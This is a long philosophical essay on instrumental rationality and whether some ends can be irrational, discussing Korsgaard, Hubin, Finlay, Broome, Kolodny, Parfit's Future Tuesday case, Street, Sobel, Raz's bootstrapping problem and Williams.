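The obvious repair is to drop the third premise and allow a gap between a person's ends and what she pursues. Korsgaard sees two ways to do this and thinks that both abandon pure instrumentalism. If we say that a person's ends are what she has reason to want, we are judging ends. If we say that they are what she "really wants", as opposed to what tempts her at the moment, we need to add that she ought to do what she really wants, and this isn't a rule about means. Korsgaard concludes that reason can't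 require us to take the means to our ends unless it also requires some ends. The abstract of *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* calls the familiar view, that the rule about means is the only rule of practical reason, "incoherent".

Korsgaard's own account starts from what it is to will an end. As Wallace (2001) summarises it, choosing to do something means accepting a kind of law about which features of one's situation give one reason to do it. On this account, a woman who resolves to get over her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror when her turn comes has broken a law she gave herself. Korsgaard adds that someone who always let fear or boredom divert her would never really will anything, and that there would be only a series of impulses, with no agent distinct from them.

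In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay objects that past resolutions don't bind us in this way. Suppose a child resolves never to make her own children eat vegetables, and never consciously gives up the resolution. She isn't irrational if she serves her daughter broccoli thirty years later. Korsgaard allows people to change their minds, as long as they don't do it all the time, but that makes it hard to say what is wrong with a single lapse.

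### What kind of error must be possible

Korsgaard's first premise, that a normative standard must be possible to break, is less simple than it sounds. In *The Error Condition*, Fix explains why people find it attractive. If fruit falls faster than a supposed law of gravity predicts, we have the law wrong. But if a driver on Route 66 keeps to the left, we don't conclude that we were wrong about American traffic law. A normative rule stays in force when people break it, so it seems that breaking it must be possible.

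The premise could still mean several things. Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, separated three versions, which Fix sets out:

- **Logical:** Some kind of action would violate the rule, whether or not the person subject to the rule could ever perform it.
- **Weak imperatival:** The person could perform an action that violates the rule, and it doesn't matter why.
- **Strong imperatival:** The person could violate the rule through a genuinely practical error, rather than only through a mistake in theoretical reasoning.

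If the lazy doctor exists, he makes a practical error. A doctor who breaks a rule only because he reasoned badly about a drug's effects meets the weak version of the requirement but not the strong one.

Lavin rejects the strong version because it rules out perfect rationality. It implies that a being who always reasoned and acted well would be subject to no rules of reason, which is odd, since we want to say that such a being follows them perfectly. He also thinks the strong version conflicts with Korsgaard's own approach. She holds that being an agent commits us to certain rules, because the capacity to act consists partly in the capacity to follow them. If it consisted equally in the capacity to break them, being an agent would not commit us simply to following them.

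Fix thinks that Lavin's criticism goes further than Lavin saw, and that the problem comes from treating error as a separate capacity. Someone who adds 36 and 18 and gets 2 is misusing the ordinary capacity to add, not using a special capacity for wrong addition. If we had separate capacities to comply and to deviate, we would need to know which one to use, and any rule for choosing between them would itself be a rule we could comply with or deviate from.

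The emptiness objection depends only on the logical version, which requires that we can describe what a mistake would be. We can do this even for a perfect reasoner, so the word "rational" still has meaning when applied to one. We can't do it for anyone if conduct defines a person's ends, or if people are rational whenever they say they are. The emptiness objection therefore applies to those definitions even if Lavin is right about perfect rationality.

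Hubin shows that a rule can guide someone even on an occasion when he can't break it. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, the experimenter told subjects to give someone electric shocks, but the shocks were fake. Suppose a subject refused to press the button because he followed a rule against harming innocent people. The rule guided him even though pressing the button couldn't have harmed anyone. Hubin therefore attributes the fault of an empty rule to the way its content depends on conduct.

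### How people betray their ends

Hubin illustrates the fault with the king in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who insists that everyone obey him. When the prince yawns, the king forbids it. The prince says he can't help it, so the king orders him to yawn. The prince is then too frightened to yawn, so the king orders him to yawn sometimes and sometimes not. When the prince asks for a sunset, the king checks an almanac and promises to command one at about twenty to eight that evening.

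Critics compare instrumentalists to a king whom nobody disobeys because he commands only what he expects to happen anyway. They say that instrumentalists likewise fit the rule about taking the means to one's ends to whatever people do. Hubin replies that the comparison holds only if a person's conduct also determines what their ends are, which instrumentalists need not accept.

In the simplest version, Amelia wants no quarrels but keeps saying things that start them, so her ends count against what she does. In another version, she works hard to keep the peace because she thinks this will make her mother less overbearing and their relationship healthier. In fact, only standing up to her mother would achieve that, so here Amelia's ends count against something she is deliberately pursuing.

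Hubin even finds a way for instrumentalists to criticise a final end. Suppose Amelia wants a healthy relationship with her mother for its own sake, but it would take so much effort that she could achieve nothing else she cares about. She knows this, but she will keep trying as long as she has the desire, so she has an instrumental reason to get rid of it if she can. Hubin's instrumentalist can't call the desire irrational in itself, but Hubin thinks that anyone who demands this has assumed that instrumentalism is false.

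The peacekeeping version is more useful for advice than for criticism. Amelia has a mistaken belief about her mother, and Hubin grants that if her belief is reasonable, her choice "does not reflect on her rationality at all". He says only that a different course would be advisable given her ends, which is what she wants to know when she asks a friend for advice. To show that instrumentalists can also call people irrational, we need an example of someone who has the facts right.

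People can break an instrumental standard of rationality. *Rationality and Reasons* (Parfit 2001) describes a guest who falsely believes that his hotel is on fire. Jumping into the canal can be rational given his belief, even though he has no reason to jump. Suppose instead that the fire is real and the guest knows it. He wants more than anything to live and believes that jumping is the only way to survive, but he stays sitting on the bed. An instrumentalist can call him irrational without judging whether he ought to want to live.

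A defender of the third premise will say that the guest can't really have wanted to live. Whether this is convincing depends on what an end is. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, takes our ends to be what is dear to us. Roughly, something is dear to a person if thinking of it fully and vividly would please them, or if thinking of its opposite would pain them. A plumber's children are dear to him even while he is thinking only about a dripping tap. By this test, the guest's joy at the thought of seeing his family again is evidence of what he wants, even while he sits there. Fehige acknowledges that his account needs adjusting for drugs, moods and habit, but it lets us identify ends without relying on what people choose.

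Finlay argues that no version of the rule that you should take the means to your ends is both possible to break and reasonable to expect people to follow. A rule to take the means to whatever you desire is easy to break, but it is too demanding. If the only way to give your wife a sapphire ring is to steal one, it is sensible to give up on the ring. A rule to either take the means or drop the desire is still too demanding. Someone who values world peace, and believes that the only way to get it is to slaughter half the world's population, needn't stop valuing peace.

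Finlay therefore replaces desires with intentions. If you intend an end and believe that some action is necessary for it, you ought to intend the action or stop intending the end. He thinks that this is reasonable and that nobody can break it. To intend an end is to intend to do what it takes, and once you believe you know what it takes, your intention is directed at that. Someone who means to avoid stepping on a kitten in the dark, and thinks that he must turn on the light to see it, intends to turn on the light. (He doesn't thereby intend to startle the fish, even if he knows that the light will startle them, because startling them is no part of how he will find the kitten.)

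An apparent violation is then usually a change of mind. Finlay says he can't imagine a smoker who lights up while still intending never to smoke again from that moment. The smoker has dropped the intention, or has told himself that the deadline hasn't passed in the Pacific time zone. The woman who walks away from the roller coaster no longer intends to ride it.

Finlay may be right about many of these cases, but his argument does not cover all of them. He treats an intention as involving a disposition to steer deliberation towards a goal, and a disposition can fail to show itself on a particular occasion, as when a careful driver forgets to check the mirror. Alex Worsnip's *Fitting Things Together* (2021) uses a similar idea to define incoherence. States of mind are incoherent if part of what it is to have them is a disposition to give one up when all of them are clearly in view. This would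 explain why Finlay finds the smoker hard to imagine, since he is imagining someone who sees everything clearly, but people who are tired, frightened or inattentive can be incoherent for quite a while.

Instrumentalists can also answer without relying on intentions, by judging an act against everything the person wants, taken together, instead of one desire at a time. This standard doesn't require someone who wants peace to slaughter half the world for it, assuming they also care about the people who would die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who wants health above all but, out of habit, intends to have a cigarette and so intends to light it. His intention to light it fits his intention to smoke, but neither fits what he most wants. The broader standard is reasonable, and people break it every day, so instrumentalism isn't empty even if Finlay is right about intentions.

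### Whether rules about means need rules about ends

Korsgaard also claims that the repair goes beyond instrumentalism, because it requires us to say that people ought to do what they really want. Hubin finds this puzzling at first, since saying that only restates instrumentalism. He thinks her real worry is about where reasons come from. Almost everyone accepts that if you have a reason to pursue an end, you have a reason to take the means to it. But this rule only transfers reasons from ends to means, so it can't give you a reason to take the means if you had no reason to pursue the end. If an instrumentalist replies that the end is itself a means to something further, that starts a regress.

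Warren Quinn raised the same worry with the example of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off, though he doesn't want to hear music or news. The disposition doesn't seem to give him any reason to turn radios on, so Quinn asks how any disposition to act could give anyone a reason. Hubin answers that a bare disposition isn't a desire in the relevant sense, just as a tendency to fall asleep in department meetings doesn't show that one values sleeping there. But he suspects that Quinn would still object if the man also had warm feelings about radios and regretted missing one.

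Hubin's main reply comes from the philosophy of law. A statute is valid if officials made it according to some more basic law, and that law may depend on another. Hans Kelsen thought that the most basic law must be valid too, and since nothing could make it valid, he said that we presuppose its validity. H. L. A. Hart thought this was confused, because the basic rule supplies the test of validity for the other laws and so is neither valid nor invalid itself. People just accept it. Hart compared Kelsen's answer to saying that we assume, but can never prove, that the standard metre bar in Paris is a metre long.

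Hubin treats final ends, the things a person values for their own sake, like Hart's basic rule. On his view, an act is "rationally advisable" if it stands in the right relation to those ends. The ends themselves are brute facts about the person, and it makes no sense to ask whether they are rationally advisable. He calls the result "groundless normativity".

This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it means, as Hubin accepts, that calling an act rationally advisable for someone doesn't endorse it. It means only that the act best serves their ends. Similarly, a person can agree that the law gives them a reason to do something and think this quite unimportant when deciding what to do. Hubin would urge people with the Nazi party's basic values to act against the reasons his theory gives them. Friends who give advice usually mean something stronger. Hubin therefore hasn't defended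 the kind of rule Korsgaard wanted, which would determine what we should do and not only what serves our ends.

### Why a person should be coherent

Someone who agrees that the hotel guest is incoherent might still ask why that matters. Lewis Carroll's story "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) suggests that the answer can't be only that he wants to be coherent, or that coherence will help him get what he wants.

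In the story, the Tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, but not the conclusion Z that follows from them. Achilles asks him to accept a third premise, that if A and B are true, Z is true. The Tortoise accepts it but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then needs another premise, that if A, B and the third premise are true, Z is true, and so on forever. The usual moral is that following a rule of inference is different from accepting one more premise.

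Peter Railton and James Dreier both used the story to think about means and ends. Suppose we give the guest a further desire, to take the means to his ends. Jumping is now a means to satisfying that desire too, but he doesn't take the means to what he wants, so he will sit there with two unsatisfied desires instead of one. Dreier concluded that the rule about means has a special status, because its authority over us can't come from a desire to follow it. Brunero (2005) argues against both philosophers' accounts of how the story bears on means and ends. He thinks the regress shows only that being instrumentally rational involves a higher-order commitment to combine willing an end with taking the necessary means.

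The regress explains why coherence can't be just another end, but it doesn't show that anyone has a reason to be coherent. John Broome takes up that question in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* (2005). He thinks you can't give yourself a reason to do something merely by making it your end, since the end may be "pointless, stupid or harmful". Yet he also thinks you are irrational if you intend an end but don't intend what you believe to be a necessary means to it. This is puzzling if intending the end gives you no reason to take the means.

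For Broome, the requirement to intend the means to your ends applies only if you believe that the means won't come about unless you intend it. For example, the Queen must be awake at six to catch her plane, but she needn't intend to be if she is getting up at five to feed the corgis. More importantly, he takes rationality to require that if you intend the end, then you intend the means, so you can satisfy the requirement by giving up the end.

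Broome uses this to answer an argument by Joseph Raz. Raz thought that if we always had a reason to be coherent, anyone who intended an end would have a reason to take the means, however bad the end was. Broome replies that a reason to do one of two things needn't be a reason to do each of them. Suppose you have a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon. You could avoid it by eating lunch or by killing yourself, but you have no reason to kill yourself. Likewise, a madman who wants to start a nuclear war might have a reason to either press the button or give up his plan, but no reason to press the button.

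That shows only that coherence *could* always give us reasons, and Broome doesn't claim that it does. He compares rationality with other sources of requirements, such as law, grammar and convention. If you offer your left hand to someone who wants to shake hands, you have broken a convention, but that doesn't settle whether you had a reason to do otherwise. Broome had once assumed that we always have reason to do what rationality requires, but by 2005 he thought the question was open. Raz thought that we have reason to be rational agents in general, because of the good we can achieve that way, but that we may have no reason to meet a particular requirement on a particular occasion.

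Niko Kolodny went further in *Why be rational?* (2005), arguing that the authority of coherence is only apparent. Suppose the guest believes that he has conclusive reason to jump. If we tell him that he is being irrational, we draw his attention to that belief. He then feels pressure that seems to come from a rule of coherence, but Kolodny thinks it comes only from the reasons the guest believes he has. If his belief is false, he may have no reason to jump at all.

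Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord also explain coherence in terms of reasons, but they keep more of its authority. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, groups them with Raz and Kolodny as philosophers who deny that there are fundamental requirements of coherence. Lord holds that being rational means responding correctly to the reasons one possesses. Kiesewetter argues that an incoherent person always has at least one attitude that goes against the reasons available to them. The guest's evidence gives him decisive reason to jump, so his mistake is that he doesn't intend to, and we needn't count his incoherence as a separate mistake.

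This approach is harder to apply when little is at stake. Suppose a woman could reasonably go to a concert tonight or stay at home. She intends to go, believes that she must buy a ticket now, and doesn't intend to buy one. Her reasons permit her to intend to go, and they permit her not to buy a ticket, yet she seems irrational. A defender of this approach can answer that intending to go is pointless if she isn't going to buy a ticket, so she has a reason to drop the intention. That may be true, but the clash between her attitudes seems to create that reason.

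Worsnip thinks coherence has some authority of its own, because the fact that certain attitudes would be incoherent together gives us a reason to exclude the combination from the options we consider when we deliberate. The woman can consider going with a ticket or staying at home without one, but she shouldn't treat planning to go without planning to buy a ticket as a third option. This role for coherence is modest, and it doesn't imply that the madman has any reason to press his button.

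Sylvan names Kieran Setiya and R. Jay Wallace among the philosophers who place the mistake in belief instead. Suppose a woman intends to go to a concert and believes that she will go only if she intends to buy a ticket, but she doesn't intend to buy one. If intending to go involves believing that she will go, then her beliefs are inconsistent, or would be if she recognized that she doesn't intend to buy a ticket. This argument depends on the assumption that intending to do something involves believing you will do it, but people do seem able to intend things that they doubt they will manage.

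Sylvan thinks all these philosophers concede too much to the rule about means. Suppose you knock before entering a friend's room because you intend to respect her privacy. Knocking is how you respect her privacy in this case, rather than a means of producing respect later. He argues that much of what passes for reasoning about means is like this, and that we can better understand its order by asking what people value and act for the sake of. Someone who values his friend's privacy but forgets to knock has still failed by a standard that comes from his own values, so Sylvan's proposal would change the content of the standard but still leave it possible to break.

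The question of authority is separate from the emptiness objection. Grammar would still have rules, and people would still break them, even if nobody had any reason to speak grammatically. Even if Kolodny is right, we can still call the guest on the bed incoherent, but his incoherence gives him no reason to jump beyond the one the fire already gives him.

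## Thought experiments about ends that seem irrational for anyone

An instrumentalist can criticise a hotel guest who knows the building is on fire and wants above all to live, but stays on his bed. Suppose the man in the next room also knows about the fire and stays, but has no wish to live and doesn't care that burning will hurt. Staying fits what he wants, but most people would still call him irrational.

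Philosophers have invented many characters like the man in the next room, who are coherent and well informed but want things that still seem crazy. If some ends are irrational for anyone who has them, then showing that an act served the agent's own ends doesn't fully answer the charge that it was irrational.

### Hume and the scratched finger

Instrumentalism could mean, among other things, that a person's practical attitudes clash only when she neglects the means to her ends. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that looks false. Someone also seems incoherent if she intends to do two things she believes she can't combine, or if she refuses to intend what she believes she ought to do.

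The version worth testing is the Desire-Based Theory, as the encyclopedia calls it. On this theory, a person has reason to do whatever would best satisfy, as a whole, her strongest present desires for things in themselves. One of these desires can count against another, as wanting health counts against wanting a cigarette, but nothing outside her desires can count against any of them. Parfit distinguishes two forms of desire-based theory. On the instrumental form, a person has a reason to do something if it might help fulfil one of her present desires. On the deliberative form, she has a reason to do it if she would be motivated to do it after learning the relevant facts and thinking them through.

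People usually trace instrumentalism to David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the ..." He said the same of choosing his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, and of preferring what he admitted was his own lesser good to his greater good.

These examples fit the Desire-Based Theory less well than they seem to. On that theory, choosing total ruin is unreasonable if it goes against the person's strongest desires, but Hume makes no such exception. He argues that reason discovers truth and falsehood, and that only things that represent the world, such as beliefs, can be true or false. Passions, intentions and actions don't represent anything, so he concludes that they can't be contrary to reason.

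That argument implies that neither bad ends nor bad choices of means are unreasonable. A driver who wants to reach Memphis might stay on Interstate 95 north because he wrongly believes it goes there. Hume would say that, strictly speaking, only the belief is unreasonable, not the intention to stay on the road. Jean Hampton, Elijah Millgram and Christine Korsgaard therefore read Hume as a sceptic about practical reason altogether rather than an instrumentalist. Kieran Setiya has argued against this reading.

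If the sceptical reading is right, an instrumentalist can't use Hume to criticise the first hotel guest, because that guest has no false beliefs for Hume to object to. The instrumentalist needs some other ground for judging means but not ends. Parfit thought there was none, because we have reasons for acting as well as for believing, and a desire can be open to criticism if it gives us no reason to act.

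### Mud and radios

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe suggested that anyone who thinks people can want anything at all try telling someone that they want a saucer of mud. The listener would probably ask what they wanted it for, and the speaker would reply that they didn't want it for anything, they just wanted it. Anscombe thought the listener would keep looking for some respect in which the mud was desirable, and wouldn't understand the speaker if there were none.

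Many answers would satisfy the listener. You might like the smell, or the mud might remind you of a river you used to swim in. The answer needn't be moral. Anscombe allowed that even Satan, who takes evil as his good in *Paradise Lost*, can explain that what he sees in it is his freedom from submission. She built the mud case to show that wanting something involves seeing some good in it.

Thomas Nagel's example of parsley on the moon suggests that this good can be very slight. A man wants there to be parsley on the moon and tries to smuggle some onto a rocket, simply because he likes the idea. Parfit called this an excellent whim and didn't consider it irrational. If liking the idea is enough, the person who wants mud can also say that he likes the idea. Anscombe's case is therefore more useful for interpreting what people want than for criticizing it. An onlooker who can't find anything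 that a speaker likes about mud should suspect a misunderstanding.

In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), Warren Quinn imagines a man who turns on every radio he sees. Quinn uses the example to argue against philosophers who define a desire as a state that disposes a person to act. By that definition the man wants the radios on, though he seems to have no reason to turn them on. Quinn concludes that a desire can justify an act only if the person sees something good in what he wants.

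Hubin replies that a bare disposition isn't a desire in the relevant sense, which lets instrumentalists accept much of this. So neither case is an example of a genuine end that is irrational.

### Future Tuesdays

Parfit's best-known example is harder to dismiss in this way, because most of the man's wants are ordinary. He is a hedonist who cares a great deal, and equally, about his experiences in every part of his future, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. But when planning ahead, he would choose an agonising operation on a Tuesday over a much less painful one on the Wednesday.

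The man has no false beliefs. He knows which operation will hurt more, that he will be the one it hurts, and that Tuesday is just a name in a conventional calendar. He also has no further purpose, such as penance or toughening himself, which Parfit accepts can make it rational to choose the worse of two pains. He chooses agony only because it will be on a Tuesday, and Parfit says that is no reason to choose it.

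Parfit didn't think all odd likes and dislikes were irrational. Some people love cold showers, and some can't bear the squeak of chalk but don't mind very similar sounds. We don't need reasons for such reactions. His criticism applies to preferences *between* experiences we already like or dislike, when those preferences depend on an arbitrary line.

Parfit answered the complaint that the example is too bizarre to be useful by comparing it with patterns closer to ordinary life. Many people care less about pain the further off it is. A man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months, and half as much about everything after that, would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks of pain in eleven months, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. Parfit also described a man who gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home but does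 nothing for those a quarter of a mile further away.

Parfit thought both men irrational, but he was more cautious about the common attitude of caring gradually less about pain further in the future. He said many writers consider this attitude irrational, but that it was perhaps defensible. His examples therefore leave much room for disagreement about real people, even if everyone agrees about the Tuesday case.

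### The argument from agony

Parfit later gave a simpler argument that doesn't need an odd calendar. It is the only one of his arguments against subjective theories of reasons that he called decisive, according to Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*. It applies to anyone who, like the man in the next room, knows that he will be in agony and has no present desire to avoid it. Roughly as Edward sets it out, the argument runs:

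1. This person has a reason to avoid future agony.
2. Subjectivism about reasons implies that he has no such reason.
3. So subjectivism about reasons is false.

Subjectivism here is the view that all of a person's reasons depend on his present desires, or on the desires he would have now after informed deliberation. Many subjectivists readily accept that someone who doesn't care about morality has no reason to be moral, but it is harder to accept that someone who doesn't care about agony he will suffer next week has no reason to avoid it.

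One might object that a sensation isn't agony unless the person wants it to stop, and Parfit agreed that this is true at the time. He thought that agony is bad because the person intensely dislikes what he is feeling, and that this dislike needs no reason. Subjectivists can therefore explain why someone in agony has a reason to end it. The difficulty is explaining why he has a reason to avoid it the week before, when he may know that he will desperately want the pain to stop and still be unmoved.

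Sobel accepts that the person has a reason to avoid the agony, but thinks subjectivists can explain that reason. People who ignore future pain usually don't picture it well. Henry Sidgwick described such pain as foreseen but not felt in advance, and an accurate impression would probably change most people's minds. Sobel doesn't rely on this, because someone could picture the pain perfectly and still not care.

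Sobel adds a rule, the Reasons Transfer Principle, to the subjectivist's account of good deliberation. Under this rule, if you will later have a reason to get something, you now have a reason to help bring it about. The rule gives no guidance until a person cares about one thing rather than another, and then it requires him to take those concerns into account in advance, without assessing them.

Parfit thought that subjectivists could require people to deliberate in certain ways but not to reach particular conclusions. Sobel answers that subjectivists have always felt free to require transitive preferences (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C), which restricts the conclusions too. If Parfit refuses to call the resulting view subjectivism, Sobel advises subjectivists to give up the name and keep the view.

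This is a good reply to the argument, and it also answers Parfit's case of the hedonist, who does mind pain when Tuesday comes. But the rule makes a certain pattern of concern irrational for everyone, whatever they want now. And if a kind man knows that he will become vicious and want to torture people, the rule would give him a reason to help his future self do it. Sobel calls such cases difficult and sets them aside. A narrower rule about agony alone would avoid this problem, but subjectivists would then have to explain why agony is special without saying, as Parfit does, that its nature gives everyone a reason to avoid it.

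### Street's defence of coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street instead defended the eccentrics in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). Her theory of reasons is a form of constructivism. *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010) summarises it as the view that a judgement about a person's reasons is correct if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. People can make mistakes on this view, because a hasty judgement may clash with others they hold more deeply, but no judgement is mistaken because of its content alone.

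Street therefore has to accept that a perfectly coherent eccentric has reasons that seem absurd to us. One example is John Rawls's intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Other examples are someone who values clasping his hands, and Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, who aims only to make other people suffer.

Street replies that we haven't imagined these people properly. A philosopher describes such a person in a sentence, and we fill in the rest from the psychology of people we know. A real person who ignored pain on Tuesdays would probably be confused, or would dread the day as it approached. An ideally coherent eccentric would have no such conflict and would be very unlike anyone we have met. Street thinks that once we imagine him in detail, he no longer seems so clearly irrational.

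She works through two versions of the Tuesday case. In one, which is close to Parfit's description, the man's preferences change at midnight. The Monday man arranges for the Tuesday man to suffer, and may have to plot to make sure he does, while the Tuesday man tries to undo the arrangement. It is almost as though a different agent took over the body once a week. We may then be disturbed because one agent is mistreating another, rather than because either is reasoning badly.

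In the other version, the man is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays even while he feels it. Street calls him Indy and supposes that some strange evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle of detachment from pain, which happens to fall on Tuesdays. On those days he is rather like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. He notices the pain but doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, so it makes sense for him to schedule operations then.

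Chappell objected in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. If you locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. His preferences may depend on this change in how pain feels to him rather than on the date.

To separate the two, Chappell imagines a machine that can produce any experience and gives Indy a choice. The machine can make him suffer intensely on Tuesday, if necessary by making him believe it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself, or moderately on Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is sane, but he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

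The dilemma works well against Indy but doesn't affect Street's other version. In that version, a critic can still find fault with the man without judging his ends on any single day, because he makes plans that he knows he will soon try to wreck. Whether he is incoherent depends on whether coherence has to hold across a whole life or only at a moment.

Caligula raises a different problem, because people's reactions to him are partly moral. A commenter on the blog exapologist (2013) reports that Street asks us to put aside our linguistic intuitions about moral reasons, which may differ from a person's reasons overall. We can then call Caligula monstrous without claiming that he has overlooked a reason of his own. This is plausible for Caligula, but it doesn't explain our reaction to the man in the next room, who needn't be harming anyone but himself.

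Some critics complain that these thought experiments offer only intuitions, and Street argues that we should also distrust those intuitions. Animals that didn't care about next week's pain would presumably have left fewer descendants, so we would think the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays was crazy whether or not he was making a mistake. She compares believing that we have found normative truths independent of our attitudes to believing that we have won a lottery. She argues that if there are such truths, we are probably as hopeless at recognising them as Caligula or the man who counts grass.

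*Moral Lottery* (2011) replies that we give every lottery ticket the same chance because we know how the draw works, and that nothing similar requires us to give every possible system of norms the same chance of being true. Someone who finds it obvious that agony matters will give the hand-clasper's system much lower odds. That seems right, but Caligula could favour his own system in the same way, so the reply is unlikely to persuade anyone who shares Street's doubts.

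The complaint about intuitions also applies to instrumentalists. They judge the guest who wants to live but stays on his bed to be irrational, which is also an intuition about a case, and evolution would have favoured it for much the same reasons. A complete sceptic about practical reason can dismiss both judgements, but an instrumentalist has to explain why we should trust the judgement about means but not the one about agony.

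### Deciding to kill

Suppose a man decides to kill his rival and needs poison to do it. If adopting an end creates a reason to take the means, he has given himself a reason to buy poison just by deciding on murder. Michael Bratman, who discussed this problem in his work on intention and planning in the 1980s, called it bootstrapping.

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, thinks we feel drawn to two competing judgments. One is that a would-be murderer surely can't create a reason to poison someone by making the killing his goal. The other is that if he keeps the goal but fails to take the means, he is irrational in the same way as someone who neglects the means to a worthy end, even if his failure is lucky for the victim.

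If intentions always created reasons, even very weak ones, the murderer would still have some reason to buy poison. The view seems harmless in a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a shopper ought to take a can of beans and has two equally good cans in front of him. If he intends to take the left one, perhaps his intention gives him slightly more reason to reach for it.

The usual solution is John Broome's point that a person can become coherent by giving up the end. It depends on the scope of the word "required", as two versions of the rule show:

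- **Narrow scope:** If you intend an end and believe that you will achieve it only if you intend the means, then you are required to intend the means.
- **Wide scope:** You are required to do at least one of the following: give up the end, give up the belief about the means, or intend the means.

The narrow rule requires the murderer to intend to buy poison, while the wide rule requires only that he resolve the conflict between planning to kill his rival and not intending the means, which he can do by sparing his rival. The wide rule explains both reactions Raz describes, since under it the murderer has no special reason to buy poison but is still at fault if he keeps his plan and neglects the means.

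But any way of removing the clash satisfies the wide rule equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who knows that she ought to give up her intention to kill her boss. Instead, she decides to poison the office coffee, which she believes is the only way to carry it out. She has done something terrible and gone against her own judgement, but she does seem to have satisfied *some* requirement. She could also have satisfied it by persuading herself, against all the evidence, that her boss would die even if she didn't poison the coffee.

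Intentions that a person can't give up also pose a problem for the wide rule. Suppose that the murderer can change neither his intention nor his belief about the poison. He can then obey the wide rule only by intending to buy the poison. If you ought to do whatever is necessary for something that you ought to do, then he ought to intend to buy it, and the bootstrapping problem returns.

Defenders of the wide rule can reject that last principle, which also faces problems in other cases. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined a Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book and can do so only if he accepts the invitation. He almost certainly won't write the review if he accepts, so perhaps he ought to decline. Alternatively, defenders can say that the wide rule is only about coherence and that people don't always have reason to obey it. That avoids bootstrapping, but then people can't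 use the rule to work out what they have reason to do.

Raz argues that reasons to take the means come from the value of what we might achieve. If you have an undefeated reason to do something, you have a reason to carry out one of the plans that would make it possible, whether or not doing it is one of your ends. His example is Annabel, who cares only about her career and has a two-year-old child. She has a reason to feed the child, so she has a reason to buy food, even though feeding him isn't one of her ends. The murderer has no reason to buy poison, because he has no reason to kill.

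Personal ends still matter on this account, but less. Annabel might have reasons to read both Joseph Conrad's *Lord Jim* and Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*, and she does nothing wrong by choosing Hardy. Her choice affects which book it makes sense for her to borrow, but it doesn't give either book its value.

Someone who accepts the Desire-Based Theory can also avoid simple bootstrapping, because deciding to do something isn't the same as wanting it most. A man who decides in a temper to commit murder, but wants far more to see his children grow up, has no overall reason to buy poison. But if all his strongest desires favour the murder, the theory implies that he does have one. Many subjectivists therefore count only the desires that a person would have after some kind of improvement.

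### Improving a person's desires

Bernard Williams held that people can correct their desires through what he called sound deliberation. They can remove false beliefs, as the man with the petrol would if he smelled his glass. They can also work out how to combine several projects, decide what would make for an entertaining evening, or imagine what an option would be like. These steps can produce new desires and destroy old ones.

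Williams's example was Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's father insists that Owen has a reason to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thought that if nothing Owen cares about supports a military career, his father is either saying something false or simply trying to bully him.

Sound deliberation needs a standard, and it isn't obvious that the agent supplies it. Williams later argued, as Sobel notes, that every rational deliberator already has a general interest in getting the facts right. The reason for correcting an agent's factual errors would then come from his own interests, but someone might lack this interest and prefer not to know what is in his glass. Sobel thinks subjectivists needn't worry about this, because they can use a single account of good deliberation for everyone, whether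 or not everyone cares about deliberating well. That makes theirs a subjective-input view.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires through what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which people repeatedly and vividly picture the relevant facts at the appropriate times. On his account, a desire is rational if it would survive this process. Someone who dreads all dogs because one bit him as a child might lose the dread after thinking often enough about how dogs usually behave.

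Brandt's test fails to rule out some odd ends and may rule out sensible ones. Parfit's hedonist already knows how much the Tuesday operation will hurt, and we can suppose that picturing the pain wouldn't make him care about it. A woman who vividly pictures her friends digesting their food might lose her wish to dine with them, but this wouldn't show that the wish was a mistake. We could exclude the facts about digestion as irrelevant, but then we would need an account of relevance. The natural one is that these facts are irrelevant because they give her no reason to stay at home.

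In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith added two claims to the usual view. First, he held that we have reason to do what fully rational versions of ourselves would *advise* us to do, which may differ from what they would do themselves. Suppose a man has just lost at squash and is so angry that he may hit his opponent. A calm version of him would go over and shake hands, but might advise the angry man to leave the court at once. Second, Smith held that full rationality includes making one's desires more coherent and unified, and he expected fully rational people to converge in what they want.

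Smith has argued that the desires of the man who ignores future Tuesdays draw an arbitrary distinction, so they are less unified than they could be, and a fully rational version of him wouldn't have them. Parfit replied that subjectivists can't call the distinction arbitrary. Preferring the less painful of two operations also draws a distinction, and nobody calls that one arbitrary. For Parfit, the difference is that the amount of pain gives us a reason to care and the day of the week doesn't, which is what subjectivists deny.

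Parfit's reply to this use of unity is persuasive. A man who cares about all his days except Tuesdays can state his policy in a sentence, and the policy is consistent. We can call it disunified only if we have already decided that Tuesdays are like other days in every way that matters. Subjectivists can still use Sobel's transfer rule, which depends on what the man will want when Tuesday comes, not on whether his policy is arbitrary.

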